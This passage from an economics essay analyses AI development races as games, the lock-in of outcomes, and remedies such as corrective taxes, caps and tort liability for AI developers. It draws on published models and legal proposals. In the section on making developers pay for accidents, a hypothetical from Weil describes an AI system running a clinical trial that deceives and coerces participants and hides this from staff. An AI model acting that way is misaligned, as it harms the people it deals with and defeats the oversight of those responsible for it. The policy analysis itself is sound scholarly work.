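| **It is cautious** | 60 | 40 − c |
| **It accelerates** | 80 − c | 60 − c |

A country gains 20 − c by accelerating when its rival is cautious. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if c is below 20 and a stag hunt if c is above 20. When the rival is accelerating, a country gains 20 by accelerating too, however large c is, because the danger already exists. A mutual race is therefore always an equilibrium.

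The danger still affects how much trust the countries need. When c is above 20, caution is the better choice if the chance that the other country will be cautious is at least 20/c, which is 40% if c is 50 and 10% if c is 200. A larger danger can therefore make caution risk dominant as well as payoff dominant, but it never makes the race unstable.

In a second version, Abraham and colleagues add the profits that countries earn before AGI arrives. With c at 10 and a 10% chance of AGI in each round, caution can be stable if it earns at least 1.1 more per round than acceleration. But faster development may well earn more before AGI arrives, which would make cooperation harder.

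### A danger that cancels out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a bleaker conclusion. Two developers can each deploy AGI. Suppose that the prize is worth 50 to whoever deploys first and nothing to the other, that deployment costs 10, and that the system has an 80% chance of being safe. If it isn't safe, the catastrophe costs each of them 200. The first developer expects

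0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 200 − 10 = −10

and the other expects −0.2 × 200 = −40. Each would therefore rather deploy and lose 10 than wait and lose 40. If the catastrophe cost 2,000, the figures would be −370 and −400, and deploying first would still be better by 30. The catastrophe lowers both payoffs equally, so it cancels out of the comparison.

With the original figures, being first is better whenever the prize is worth more than 12.5, but deployment is worthwhile only above 62.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". A worse catastrophe widens it by raising the prize needed to make deployment worthwhile, without changing the prize at which developers deploy.

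The comparison leaves out the case where neither deploys and both get 0. If a developer expects its rival to wait, it should wait too, because deploying would lose it 10. As in the table for the two countries, the danger cancels out only if the other side races. With a catastrophe of 200, a developer should wait if it is at least 75% sure that its rival will wait, but with a catastrophe of 2,000 it needs to be only 7.5% sure.

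Tan leaves this out on purpose, because the paper is about a race already under way, in which each side assumes the other will accelerate. There is a good argument for this. Suppose the prize is growing and one developer plans to deploy when it reaches 62.5. The other would do better to deploy at 62 and lose 0.4 than to wait and lose 40. The first would then want to deploy earlier still, and so on down to 12.5. But the argument holds only if somebody is willing to deploy eventually and no agreement or threat can hold the two back in the meantime.

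Distrust makes matters worse. If each developer thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%, letting the rival go first looks more dangerous than going first itself. Tan calls this extra reason to deploy a "saviour premium", which grows with the size of the catastrophe. With these beliefs, each developer in the example would wait only if it thought there was more than a one-in-three chance that the other would wait too, however terrible the catastrophe. Developers who worry about the danger and also think themselves unusually careful may therefore race harder than those who worry less.

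Tan calculates two ways to delay deployment until it is worthwhile for the two developers together, which in the example means until the prize reaches 112.5. The first developer could face a liability of 400, twice the cost of the catastrophe to each of them, if its system turned out to be unsafe. A liability of 200 would already close the suicide region, and the doubling is there to count the rival's loss as well. Alternatively, the developers could agree to share the prize. The share that the second one must receive is

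0.2 × 200 / (10 + 2 × 0.2 × 200)

or about 44%. At half the prize, there would be no advantage in being first. Tan concedes that nobody could put up twice the cost of global ruin as collateral, but a smaller liability would still delay deployment somewhat.

Tan also predicts that a limited disaster would not stop the race, because the winner would still take everything. That follows if the rival is certain to race. In a stag hunt, though, a disaster that everyone sees could work like the public announcement in the country of shocks, by changing what each side expects of the other.

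### When one side's restraint reduces the danger

In two other models, a large enough danger can stop the race altogether. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), two states each choose to race or pause. A pausing state can still win, and does so safely, but a win by a racing state carries a 15% chance of catastrophe. A state that races against a pausing one wins 82% of the time when the two are evenly matched, the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about the technology.

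Their formulas then give three ranges for the ratio of how bad a catastrophe is to how good winning is. Below about 1.6, only a mutual race is stable. Between 1.6 and 8.9, a mutual race and a mutual pause are both stable. Above 8.9, each state does best to pause even if the other races, because pausing leaves an 18% chance that the careful side wins and nothing goes wrong.

Unequal states may choose differently. In a race where the leader would win 88% of the time if both followed the same policy, the leader pauses and the laggard races when a catastrophe is between about 1.4 and 3.6 times as bad as winning is good. This is because the leader expects to win often enough without racing, while the laggard has little chance unless it cuts corners.

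Roussel and colleagues argue that a pause is becoming more plausible because experts, the public and governments now take the danger more seriously. Their evidence includes open letters, opinion polls and the founding of government safety institutes. This evidence suggests growing concern, but it can't show whether any government thinks a catastrophe is 1.6 or 8.9 times as bad as winning is good.

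*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two firms that choose over time how fast to develop AI, from zero to full speed, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the more capable firm gets ahead of safety, both face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability increases and shrink at the smaller rate β as its rival's capability increases. "Pacing" means staying level with safety.

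Let g be the speed of safety research as a fraction of full speed. The result depends on the effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would make racing from the safety line exactly as valuable as it is under the real, changing risk. The cutoffs are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. In Fudenberg and Koh's main numerical example, g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

| Effective hazard | Stable | Better for both firms |
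|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing | Racing |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | Racing and pacing | Pacing |
| Above 1 | Pacing | Pacing |

When only racing is stable, the firms aren't in a trap, because the extra growth is worth the risk to them, though it may not be to anyone else. They are in a trap only in the middle range, where both racing and pacing are stable and the game is a stag hunt. Patience makes pacing easier to sustain. So does faster safety research, because firms then give up less growth to stay level with it.

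In the example, the effective hazard is 0.9 and one firm has a small lead. Its future profits are worth 0.345 on the model's scale if it races, 0.340 if it slows to the pace of safety and its rival catches up and races on, and 0.370 if the rival catches up and then slows down too. The leader should therefore slow down if it sees at least a 17% chance that its rival will join it. The parameters are only illustrative, but they show that a firm can lose very little by slowing down first.

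The calculation assumes that each firm can see what the other is doing. But if firms keep new models secret for six months and safety advances at half of full speed, a firm that secretly races gains a lead of three months of full-speed progress before its rival notices. In the middle range, pacing may then last only if the secrecy is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators with access to internal models could shorten it.

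According to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for pacing in September 2026, and the heads of several other American AI companies soon supported the idea. By Aumann's reasoning, their words are weak evidence that the companies will slow down. Letting evaluators in would be better evidence, because a company that was secretly racing would have something to hide.

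The models disagree mainly about what happens to the danger when one side holds back and the other doesn't.

| Model | Effect of one side's restraint on the danger | Stable outcome if the danger is very large |
|---|---|---|
| Tan | None | Racing |
| Abraham and colleagues | None | Racing or mutual caution |
| Roussel and colleagues | Lowers it, because the careful side may win | Pausing |
| *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | Lowers it while the careful firm is ahead | Pacing |

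One developer's restraint seems to have some effect, and in Gan's model too, each lab adds danger of its own. But the effect may be small. A leader three months ahead of several careless rivals can delay the most dangerous systems by about three months. The pessimistic models are then closer to the truth, and the leader needs good reason to think the others will follow.

### Where the danger begins

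In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms also know exactly where safety ends. Experiments about climate change suggest that this knowledge matters a great deal. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) describes laboratory games in which groups had to cooperate to avoid crossing a dangerous threshold. Success was "virtually assured" when players knew where the threshold was, even if they were unsure how bad crossing it would be. Not knowing its location turned the game back into a prisoner's dilemma, and cooperation fell.

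A simpler example shows why. Ten countries can each make a cut in emissions that costs 1, and a disaster would cost each of them 5. If they know that preventing it takes all ten cuts and nine countries have made theirs, the tenth will pay 1 to avoid losing 5. If instead the number of cuts required is equally likely to be anything from one to ten, each cut lowers the chance of disaster by ten percentage points. That is worth 0.5 to the country that makes the cut and 5 to all ten together. No country will pay 1 for a benefit of 0.5, although all of them would be better off if everyone did.

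Cooperation can survive a little uncertainty about the number of cuts needed. If that number is equally likely to be seven, eight, nine or ten, the last cut lowers the risk by 25 percentage points and is worth 1.25, so a country will make it if the others make theirs. If the range is five to ten, the last cut is worth only 0.83 and cooperation breaks down. Barrett and Dannenberg predicted a dividing line of this kind in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, and in their experiments people's behaviour changed sharply around it.

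Nobody knows how capable an AI system must be before people lose control of it, and estimates vary widely, so AI developers are in a worse position than the groups that succeeded in the laboratory. Research that narrows down where the danger begins may therefore do more for cooperation than warnings that a catastrophe would be even worse than people think. Developers also have more to gain by holding out, because one that refuses to slow down may win the race, whereas a country that refuses to cut emissions saves money.

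## Irreversible losses and lock-in

In a stag hunt, hunters who have settled for hares can still go after a stag next season if they come to trust each other. Other losses are harder to undo. Lock-in is a state that is difficult or impossible to leave once reached, even if a better one was available earlier. It can make a tax ineffective even when the authority has full power to collect it and knows how much harm each polluter causes.

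### A tax that falls to zero

Mallory (1988), in *La pollution est non convexe*, describes an abattoir that pollutes a river upstream of a brewery. Suppose the abattoir produces ten tonnes of waste a day and can clean up any part of it for $40 a tonne. Each tonne in the river costs the brewery $100, so six tonnes wipe out its daily profit of $600 and it closes. Waste beyond six tonnes does no further harm, because the brewery has already closed.

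| Tonnes in the river | Brewery's profit | Abattoir's cleaning costs | Profit minus cleaning costs | Harm from one more tonne |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $600 | $400 | $200 | $100 |
| 3 | $300 | $280 | $20 | $100 |
| 6 | $0 | $160 | −$160 | $0 |
| 8 | $0 | $80 | −$80 | $0 |
| 10 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A clean river is worth $200 a day more than a filthy one. But if all ten tonnes are already going into the river, cleaning up the first four costs $160 and saves nothing. As with the tax on hares, an official who measures the harm at this point will set the tax at zero. Unlike Clara in the insurance office, the brewer hasn't changed his mind. He would still like to brew, but the official's measurement no longer includes the harm.

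Economists call this a non-convexity. They usually assume that each extra tonne does at least as much harm as the one before, so there is one best level of pollution and small improvements lead to it. The table has two local optima, at zero and ten tonnes, because a small move away from either makes things worse. William Baumol and David Bradford, and separately David Starrett, showed in 1972 that large harms can have this effect. Baumol and Oates (1988), in *Detrimental externalities and nonconvexities in the production set*, add that taxes can't remove the problem, because they change what people choose but not what is technically possible. Prices may even lead the economy away from the best outcome.

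Closing the brewery isn't always a mistake. If it earned only $300 a day, keeping the river clean would cost more than it was worth. The official therefore has to compare whole outcomes, not just the effects of one more tonne.

Kaplow and Shavell (2002), in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*, recommend a different kind of tax, equal to the total harm, which solves the problem for a single polluter. The abattoir would owe $600 a day for releasing everything, so it would spend $400 on cleaning up instead. But they note that when many small firms pollute together, each in effect faces a flat rate equal to the harm from one more unit at the current total. Suppose that ten abattoirs release a tonne each. None can revive the brewery by cleaning up alone, so each adds nothing to the harm, owes nothing and carries on. If all ten were clean, any that stopped cleaning would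 save $40 and owe $100. Even a perfectly measured tax of this sort therefore leaves both outcomes stable, the one where all ten pollute and the one where all ten are clean.

A Pigouvian tax avoids this problem because it depends on the harm at the efficient level of pollution. For the abattoirs that harm is $100 a tonne, and a tax of that amount would make them all clean up. But to set the tax, an official has to know what a clean river would be worth to a brewery that may have closed years ago. Because harm is hard to measure, Baumol and Oates (1971), in *The Use of Standards and Prices for Protection of the Environment*, propose that governments choose a standard of environmental quality and use taxes to reach it cheaply.

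It isn't clear how often the problem arises. Mallory's real example is a dump for toxic liquids that opened in sandy soil near Montreal in the 1960s. An incinerator replaced it in 1972, but in 1982 Quebec had to ban many farms and a large cannery from using the groundwater. The case shows that harm can come in sudden steps, but Mallory gives no figures for the damage or the cost of preventing it, so we can't tell whether a gradually adjusted tax would have got stuck at a local optimum. He quotes the economist Paul Burrows, who doubted that such cases were typical and pointed out that even a local optimum may be much better than no policy. Mallory answers that drinking, fishing and food processing each become impossible at a different level of pollution, so there are probably many such steps.

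### The value of waiting

Suppose an irreversible project will turn out to be worth either 100 or −60, with equal odds. Acting now is worth 20 on average, so it is better than never acting. But suppose you could wait to learn the result before deciding, and waiting would reduce the project's value by 10 if you then went ahead. Half the time you would go ahead and get 90, and the other half you would walk away with nothing, so waiting is worth 45 on average.

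Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made this point in 1974 about the development of wild land, and Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck built a theory of business investment on it in 1994. Waiting has an advantage because a failure can't be undone. If you could undo it without loss, acting now would be worth 50, and you would have no reason to wait.

A rival can destroy this value. Suppose that if the rival acts first, it keeps the 100 when the project succeeds, but a failure costs each of you 60. Coming second is then worth −30. If the rival will act first with probability q whenever you wait, waiting is worth

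45(1 − q) − 30q = 45 − 75q

This is less than 20 if q is above one third. If the rival is certain to act, you have to choose between 20 and −30, and the information you could have gathered is worth nothing. If you both rush and are equally likely to be first, you can each expect −5, compared with 22.5 if you both waited for the result and then tossed a coin for the right to act.

Tan applies this reasoning to the race for AGI but notes an exception. Helen Weeds found in 2002 that rivals in a research race may both hold back if the technology is uncertain enough. In Tan's account, reliable monitoring could restore the value of waiting while it showed that the rival was far from being able to deploy, but it could set off an all-out race once it showed that the rival was close.

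### How quickly to adopt a dangerous technology

Firms may also rush without a race, if they bear only part of the harm. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector can switch to a new, faster-growing technology such as generative AI. The technology may cause a disaster, and some sectors that have adopted it won't be able to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, so it is best to adopt the technology gradually, starting with the sectors where the harm would be smallest.

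In their illustration, there is a 20% chance that the technology is dangerous. If it is, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average, and half of the sectors using the technology are stuck with it. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%. Faster progress calls for more patience because a more powerful technology does more damage. It also puts more of the benefits in the distant future, so a short delay costs relatively little. (The result reverses for sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output.)

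A tax can produce the right pace if each sector has its own rate. The rate is the yearly chance of disaster, times the chance of being stuck, times the present value of the harm that the firm ignores. With the slower growth rate, a firm that ignored yearly harm equal to its own output would initially owe

0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.04 − 0.026) ≈ 0.36

or 36% of its output. After 20 years without a disaster the figure would be about 15%. So irreversibility alone doesn't defeat a tax, provided that firms pay it in advance. After a disaster, firms that can abandon the technology will do so anyway and the rest can't, so a tax would change nothing.

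A single tax rate for all sectors works only if the sectors that would do the most harm to society also bear the most harm themselves. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI disinformation, which might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. A uniform tax would delay the platforms, but it would delay every sector that would bear more harm itself for at least as long, so the platforms would still be among the first to adopt. A government could instead let low-harm sectors adopt the technology freely and ban it in the others until a set date, which Acemoglu and Lensman call a regulatory sandbox. In their model, some sandbox always improves on no regulation, and adding a tax improves the outcome further.

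Disagreement about the risk causes another problem, according to *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023). Suppose that a regulator sees a 10% chance that a product will do $1 billion of harm, while its developer sees a 1% chance. If the developer is liable for the harm, it expects to pay $10 million, not the $100 million that the regulator's estimate implies. The regulator could correct for this if it knew what the developer believed, but it can't observe that. The paper proposes that the regulator first decide whether a product needs limited testing, and then use the results to approve or withdraw it. This is a good solution if the tests can reveal the danger.

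If testing can't reveal a technology's harms, people may have to use it to discover them. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, finds that learning through use generally favours faster adoption, especially if adoption is reversible. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns equally fast no matter how few sectors use the technology. Their case for delay is therefore strongest for irreversible harms that testing can reveal, and much weaker for ordinary faults that users will find and developers can fix.

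### Worse technologies that win

In 1985 the economist Paul David argued that the QWERTY keyboard had survived because typists learned the layout offices already had, and offices kept buying it because typists knew it. W. Brian Arthur gave a general model of this process in 1989. In one of his examples, technology A is worth 10 to its first user and gains 0.1 in value with each user, while technology B starts at 4 and gains 0.3. The first person chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the next person, and so on. After 100 users A is worth 20, but B would have been worth 34 if they had all chosen it.

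Subsidies totalling about 63, spread over the first 20 users, would have been enough to start everyone on B. Once 100 people have chosen A, the subsidies needed are about 435, spread over the next 54 users. Early users of B would have helped later ones without being paid for it, so this is an externality, but correcting it now costs almost seven times as much.

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubt that this happens often. In 1990 they showed that the evidence for the rival Dvorak keyboard was poor. The most famous trial, by the US Navy, seems to have involved Dvorak himself, and a more careful government study in 1956 found no advantage in retraining typists. They also argued that a choice that looks bad in hindsight isn't a market failure if it was sensible given what people knew. The market has failed only if people could have avoided the mistake and been better off overall, and proven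 cases of that are rare. If B is much better, its owner can give it away to the first 20 users and charge the rest.

This reply is strong for keyboards and video recorders. It is weaker when nobody can own the better path and charge for it, as with an industry-wide habit of careful testing, or when the harm falls on people who aren't customers.

Pollution is an example of the second kind. In *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (2012), Daron Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion, Leonardo Bursztyn and David Hemous model scientists who can improve either clean or dirty technology. If the dirty technology is ahead, improving it is more profitable, so scientists work on it and it stays ahead until the environment collapses. A carbon tax combined with subsidies for clean research can move scientists to the clean technology. If the two technologies are close enough substitutes, the policy can be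 temporary, because scientists will keep improving the clean one once it is ahead. Delay makes the eventual transition longer and more costly.

### Can automation lock in?

In *The Reverse Big Push*, Banerjee and Wang (2026) study whether automation could trap a local economy in a similar way. Firms such as law offices and design studios each decide whether to keep a full team that works with AI or to replace part of the team. Employees spend much of their pay locally, which brings customers to other firms. A firm with a full team earns more from each extra customer but pays more in wages, so keeping the team may be profitable only if most other firms keep theirs. The local economy can then settle into either high or low employment, and it is better off with high employment.

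With Banerjee and Wang's central figures, both outcomes are stable only if automation replaces between 36% and 39% of each team. Below that range every firm keeps its team, and above it every firm automates. The range shrinks further if wages fall when firms lay people off. Banerjee and Wang present these numbers as an illustration, but this kind of lock-in seems to require a rather special combination of circumstances.

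They also show that an ordinary Pigouvian subsidy may be too small to persuade any firm to rebuild its team first, in which case the government would need to add a temporary "bridge" of extra support. Their central figures don't seem to require one. If automation replaces 37.5% of a team and wages stay fixed, the first firm to rebuild loses about 1.8% of a full payroll, while the ordinary subsidy would be at least 6%, assuming that automated firms break even. The bridge becomes necessary in more extreme cases, such as some with stronger effects on local spending.

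An ordinary tax also works in *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), where each firm automates too much because it bears only part of the resulting fall in demand. The loss grows with the square of the gap between private and social incentives, so a tax that closes half the gap removes three quarters of the loss. Even an inaccurate tax is well worth having in that model, whereas a tax of $30 a tonne would not help the brewery.

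Lock-in could be much harder to reverse if it affected the government itself. If people had lost their influence in the way *Gradual Disempowerment* describes, those in power might have no reason to provide a way out.

### A remedy with a deadline

These results don't refute the reduction thesis as a whole. Economists discovered non-convexity, option value and increasing returns, so a defender of the classification claim can cite all three. These concepts also explain how a group gets stuck, at least when its members' preferences stay the same.

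The claim about remedies is weaker, because a tax on today's marginal harm would leave the ten abattoirs in place. Economists can instead recommend a ban, a temporary subsidy or a tax based on a better outcome, but a government then has to judge an outcome that nobody can currently observe. It also has to act in time, because although cleaning the river may bring back a brewery, no later payment can restore an extinct species or reverse a catastrophe that kills everyone.

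## Taxes and liability for AI developers

A Pigouvian tax needs a base that officials can measure, an estimate of the harm that one more unit does at the efficient level, and an authority that all the competitors must obey. A $999 tax on fish farms without filters would be easy to run because an inspector can see whether a filter is on, everyone knows what the waste costs the other farms, and one government rules the whole lake. AI developers are harder to tax on all three counts. Baumol and Oates, writing about ordinary pollution in 1971, said that such taxes had rarely proved feasible in practice.

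### A price or a limit

A government that can't tax an activity accurately might cap it instead. *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), by the economist Martin Weitzman, works out when a cap is the better choice. The choice matters when regulators don't know what it costs firms to comply. If they knew everything, they could match the result of any tax with a cap.

Suppose a factory can clean up its waste, and each tonne costs $10 more to clean than the one before. The regulator expects the fifth tonne to cost $50 to clean, and cleaning it is worth $50 to the town. But costs are equally likely to turn out $20 per tonne higher or $20 per tonne lower than expected. The regulator can order the factory to clean five tonnes or charge it $50 for each tonne it leaves. Under the charge, the factory cleans three tonnes if costs are high and seven if they are low.

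| How fast the value of cleaning falls | Best amount to clean (high or low costs) | Amount under the charge | Amount under the order | Average advantage of the charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 with each tonne | 3.3 or 6.7 tonnes | 3 or 7 | 5 | $16 |
| $40 with each tonne | 4.6 or 5.4 tonnes | 3 or 7 | 5 | −$60 |

In general, the advantage of the charge is

σ²(c − b) / 2c²

where c is how steeply the cost of another tonne rises (here $10), b is how steeply its value falls, and σ² is the variance of the cost (here 20², or 400). A limit is therefore better whenever b is larger than c. Uncertainty about the benefits doesn't affect the choice, provided it is unrelated to the uncertainty about costs.

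At a threshold, b is enormous. Weitzman gives the example of a rescue operation that needs a certain number of aircraft. Offering a price would be a poor way to get them, because too few might come. Similarly, if developers were sure to lose control of their systems at a known level of capability, a cap just below that level would be much safer than a tax, because a lab that found progress cheaper than the regulator expected would pay the tax and go past it.

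But nobody knows where the threshold is, which weakens the case for a cap. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and the threshold is equally likely to be at any of the next ten levels of capability. Each level then adds the same $100 billion of expected harm, so b is zero and Weitzman's rule favours the tax. Uncertainty about the threshold therefore makes a flat tax more accurate, although it also makes voluntary cooperation harder, as the climate experiments showed.

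Kaplow and Shavell object that regulators don't have to choose between a flat rate and a limit. They recommend a tax that varies with the harm, under which the factory would choose to clean 4.6 or 5.4 tonnes. A limit is a crude schedule of charges, with a rate that is zero up to the limit and infinite above it. This reply is convincing for a single firm. When several firms cause the harm together, the right rate for each depends on what the others do, and none of them knows it until all have reported. Kaplow and Shavell think the tax still has the advantage. This is more plausible for sulphur dioxide, where firms can learn from one week's emissions before the next, than for a race that happens once.

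Weitzman also found that prices work better when there are many producers with unrelated costs, because the firms that can comply cheaply make most of the changes. This benefit would be small with only a handful of AI labs using similar methods.

### What a charge on speed would look like

Gan's model of three racing labs gives an idea of how large a corrective charge might be. Gan doesn't propose a tax, so what follows is a calculation from the model. A racing lab stops slowing down when the danger that another month of delay would remove on its own account, V/N, equals what the month costs it, r + κ(N − 1)π/N. Under the common rule, the labs stop where V = r, and V/N is then only r/N. A charge for each month that a lab gains closes the gap if it equals

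r + κ(N − 1)π/N − r/N = ((N − 1)/N)(r + κπ)

With three labs, a monthly discount rate r of 0.25%, and κπ at 3.75%, this is two thirds of 4%, or about 2.7% of the lab's expected earnings. A lab that expects to earn $200 billion would pay $5.3 billion for each month gained, and would then accept the common pace.

About $5 billion of the charge is for the winnings the lab takes from its rivals by arriving earlier. Only $0.3 billion is for the danger it puts them in, because at the common pace one more month of delay removes very little danger. During the race, the danger part would be $11 billion, so an official who measured the harm then would set the charge three times too high. In the brewery example, an official who measured the harm beside the closed brewery would set the charge too low.

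The calculation leaves out everyone outside the three labs. If a catastrophe cost outsiders ten times what the labs are worth together, the charge at the same pace would be $5 billion a month higher. But outsiders also gain from getting useful technology sooner, which would lower the charge.

An authority could not observe most of these inputs. It could count the labs and look up interest rates, but Gan assumes the size of the prize and the value of a head start, κ. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the same method gives a charge of about 0.5%, less than a fifth of the charge at 75%.

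The tax base is just as hard to measure, because an official can't tell how many months a lab has gained without knowing when it would have finished at the common pace. Officials could instead tax the computing power a lab uses for research. But in the model, shifting one more percentage point of a lab's computing power to research brings completion forward by 0.11 months if the lab already uses half for research, and by about 1.5 months if it uses 5%. The right charge for that percentage point would be roughly $0.6 billion in the first case and $8 billion in the second, so a single rate would be badly wrong for one of them.

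### When dearer computing power makes a race safer

Even a tax that slowed every lab could make a catastrophe more likely, if it also reduced their safety work. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers who buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Performance is proportional to the computing power spent on it, raised to the power β. A developer's odds of avoiding a disaster are proportional to

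(computing power spent on safety)^α / (performance)^θ

so θ measures how much harder it is to make a more capable system safe. When the developers are identical, a higher price for computing power makes a safe outcome more likely only if θ is greater than α/β.

Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a price rise leads every developer to halve both kinds of spending. Performance falls by 29%. If θ is 2, each developer's odds of avoiding disaster rise by 41%, because weaker systems are easier to make safe and this outweighs the lost safety work. If θ is 0.5, the odds fall by 16%, because the lost safety work matters more. Jensen and colleagues try many values of θ but don't measure the real one, which a government would need to know before taxing chips.

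They also consider giving one developer cheaper computing power than its rivals. A large enough subsidy puts the others out of contention, and the favoured developer can then afford to be careful. This works only if it has no reason to hurry apart from the race, which is doubtful for a company that wants its profits soon. Smaller subsidies can backfire. Helping the developer that fears a disaster more may push its less worried rival to cut corners to keep up, and the total risk can rise. (Jensen and colleagues checked these claims by solving the model for many sets of numbers, without proving them in general.)

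A tax that exempted safety research would avoid the first problem. But developers use the same chips for safety and capability research, and they would have a strong incentive to describe capability research as safety research.

### What governments could tax

In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) compare the tax bases that officials could measure. They think such taxes could discourage harm, compensate people who lose from AI, and pay for oversight. A base that suits one of these purposes can be useless for another.

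| What the government taxes | Main weakness as a way to reduce danger |
|---|---|
| Paid use of AI models, for instance per token (a short piece of text) | Misses the training of new models |
| Purchases of computing power | Misses companies that own their data centres |
| Electricity and water at data centres | Covers training and use, but can't easily separate AI from other computing |
| Profits above some threshold | Doesn't depend on how dangerous the developer's work is |

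Companies can easily escape some of these taxes by moving abroad. A company can train a model in another country, but most of its customers stay where they are, so a tax on use is harder to avoid than a tax on data centres. However, Faivre and Cen also argue that governments should tax irreversible harms close to where they start, which for a dangerous new model means taxing its development, well before a tax on use would apply.

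They think taxes are unsuitable for some harms. A tax on discrimination or privacy violations would imply that a company may violate people's rights as long as it pays. Catastrophic risk poses a different problem, because any estimate of its probability is speculative. For the dangers of very large models, they suggest a tax on excess profits, though they concede that it wouldn't put a price on particular harms.

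This concession may not go far enough. In a race, excess profits are a large part of the prize, so taxing them gives labs less reason to hurry. If a government took two thirds of the prize in Gan's model, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 49%, and nobody would need to measure a lab's speed. But the tax would work only if the labs believed that the government could still collect from the winner, and it would do nothing about a developer that wanted power or fame more than money.

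Faivre and Cen describe several government measures and other proposals as of July 2026, none of which, on their account, charges developers for the speed or danger of their research. Virginia had approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to the electricity that data centres use, and Ohio and Utah had moved to restrict their incentives for data centres. Senator Bernie Sanders had introduced a bill for a one-time tax on large AI companies, payable in shares, to start a public wealth fund. Senator Mark Kelly had proposed a fund for workers, infrastructure and the environment, with contributions from technology companies, and Senator Elizabeth Warren had called for an AI tax with attention to energy use. Within the industry, Dario Amodei had stressed taxation as a way to share the gains if AI displaces workers, and OpenAI had revived a proposal by its chief executive,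 Sam Altman, to distribute gains from the ownership of AI.

The case for taxing electricity depends partly on why bills rise near data centres. Faivre and Cen treat residents' higher bills as a sign of an externality. If bills rise only because demand has risen, the harm is pecuniary, since whoever sells the power gains what the residents lose. There is a real externality if a utility builds capacity for a data centre, the data centre uses less than expected, and the utility spreads the cost over everyone else. Ohio addresses this by making large data centres pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years, whether they use it or not.

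### Making developers pay for accidents

A government can let courts measure the harm after it happens instead of estimating it in advance. Gabriel Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that this suits AI better than a tax. He expects that it will often be possible to trace an accident to the AI system that caused it, but hard to say how much risk a lab's decision adds. A tax suits carbon dioxide better because each tonne adds a fairly predictable amount to climate damage, and nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular emitter.

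Weil, a law professor, favours strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm its system causes even if it took reasonable care. Under the usual negligence rule, a developer is not liable if it follows established practice. Strict liability also gives it a reason to develop new precautions.

But a company can lose no more than it has. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it couldn't pay the damages it might owe. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion must choose between two designs. The first has a 10% chance of doing $20 billion of harm, and the second has a 1% chance of doing $1 trillion. The expected harm is $2 billion for the first and $10 billion for the second. But the developer expects to pay $2 billion in damages for the first and only $0.5 billion for the second, because it would be bankrupt after paying $50 billion. It will therefore choose the second, which has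 five times the expected harm. In Noema, Weil likewise argues that a company whose system kills a million people has no financial reason to care whether the harm gets worse once the damages exceed everything it owns.

This flaw is serious if, as Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. He therefore wants courts to charge developers for the risk of these catastrophes when their systems cause smaller harms.

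In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from the staff. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $2 billion, so each participant receives another $20 million in punitive damages. A developer that expects such judgments has a reason to prevent the catastrophe, even though no one could make it pay for the catastrophe itself.

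The sum is right only if every such deployment ends in a lawsuit. If nine out of ten equally risky deployments cause no visible harm, the court would have to award about $20 billion in the tenth case to have the same effect, and fewer developers could pay. American courts would also resist, because they usually require malice or recklessness for punitive damages and dislike awards many times the actual harm. Here the award would be 200 times the harm. Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could change these rules.

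Estimating the risk of a catastrophe that didn't happen is harder still. Weil answers that every policy to reduce AI risk relies on such an estimate, and that a jury at least knows how one system failed. This is a good reply to anyone who prefers regulation, but it doesn't make the estimate reliable. A jury that put the chance of catastrophe at 0.02% instead of 0.2% would cut the award by 90%.

Another objection is that courts develop new rules too slowly to keep up with AI. Weil replies that developers take precautions because they fear a judgment, so a legislature could set clear rules before any case reaches a court. That answers the objection, but it doesn't help with a catastrophe that leaves no company to sue and perhaps no court to sue it in. Weil concedes that nobody could enforce a judgment then, and a developer won't fear a judgment it knows nobody can enforce. For the largest harms,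 deterrence therefore depends on liability for near misses or on money set aside beforehand, like the collateral in Tan's model.

The near misses may never happen, either because a system behaves well until it can do enormous damage, or because developers learn to prevent embarrassing small failures without making a large one less likely. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts the second danger. He suggests that punitive damages should depend heavily on how closely the small harm is linked to the large risk, so that developers gain most by fixing the faults that the two share. This refinement is sensible, but juries would have to estimate another quantity that nobody can measure.

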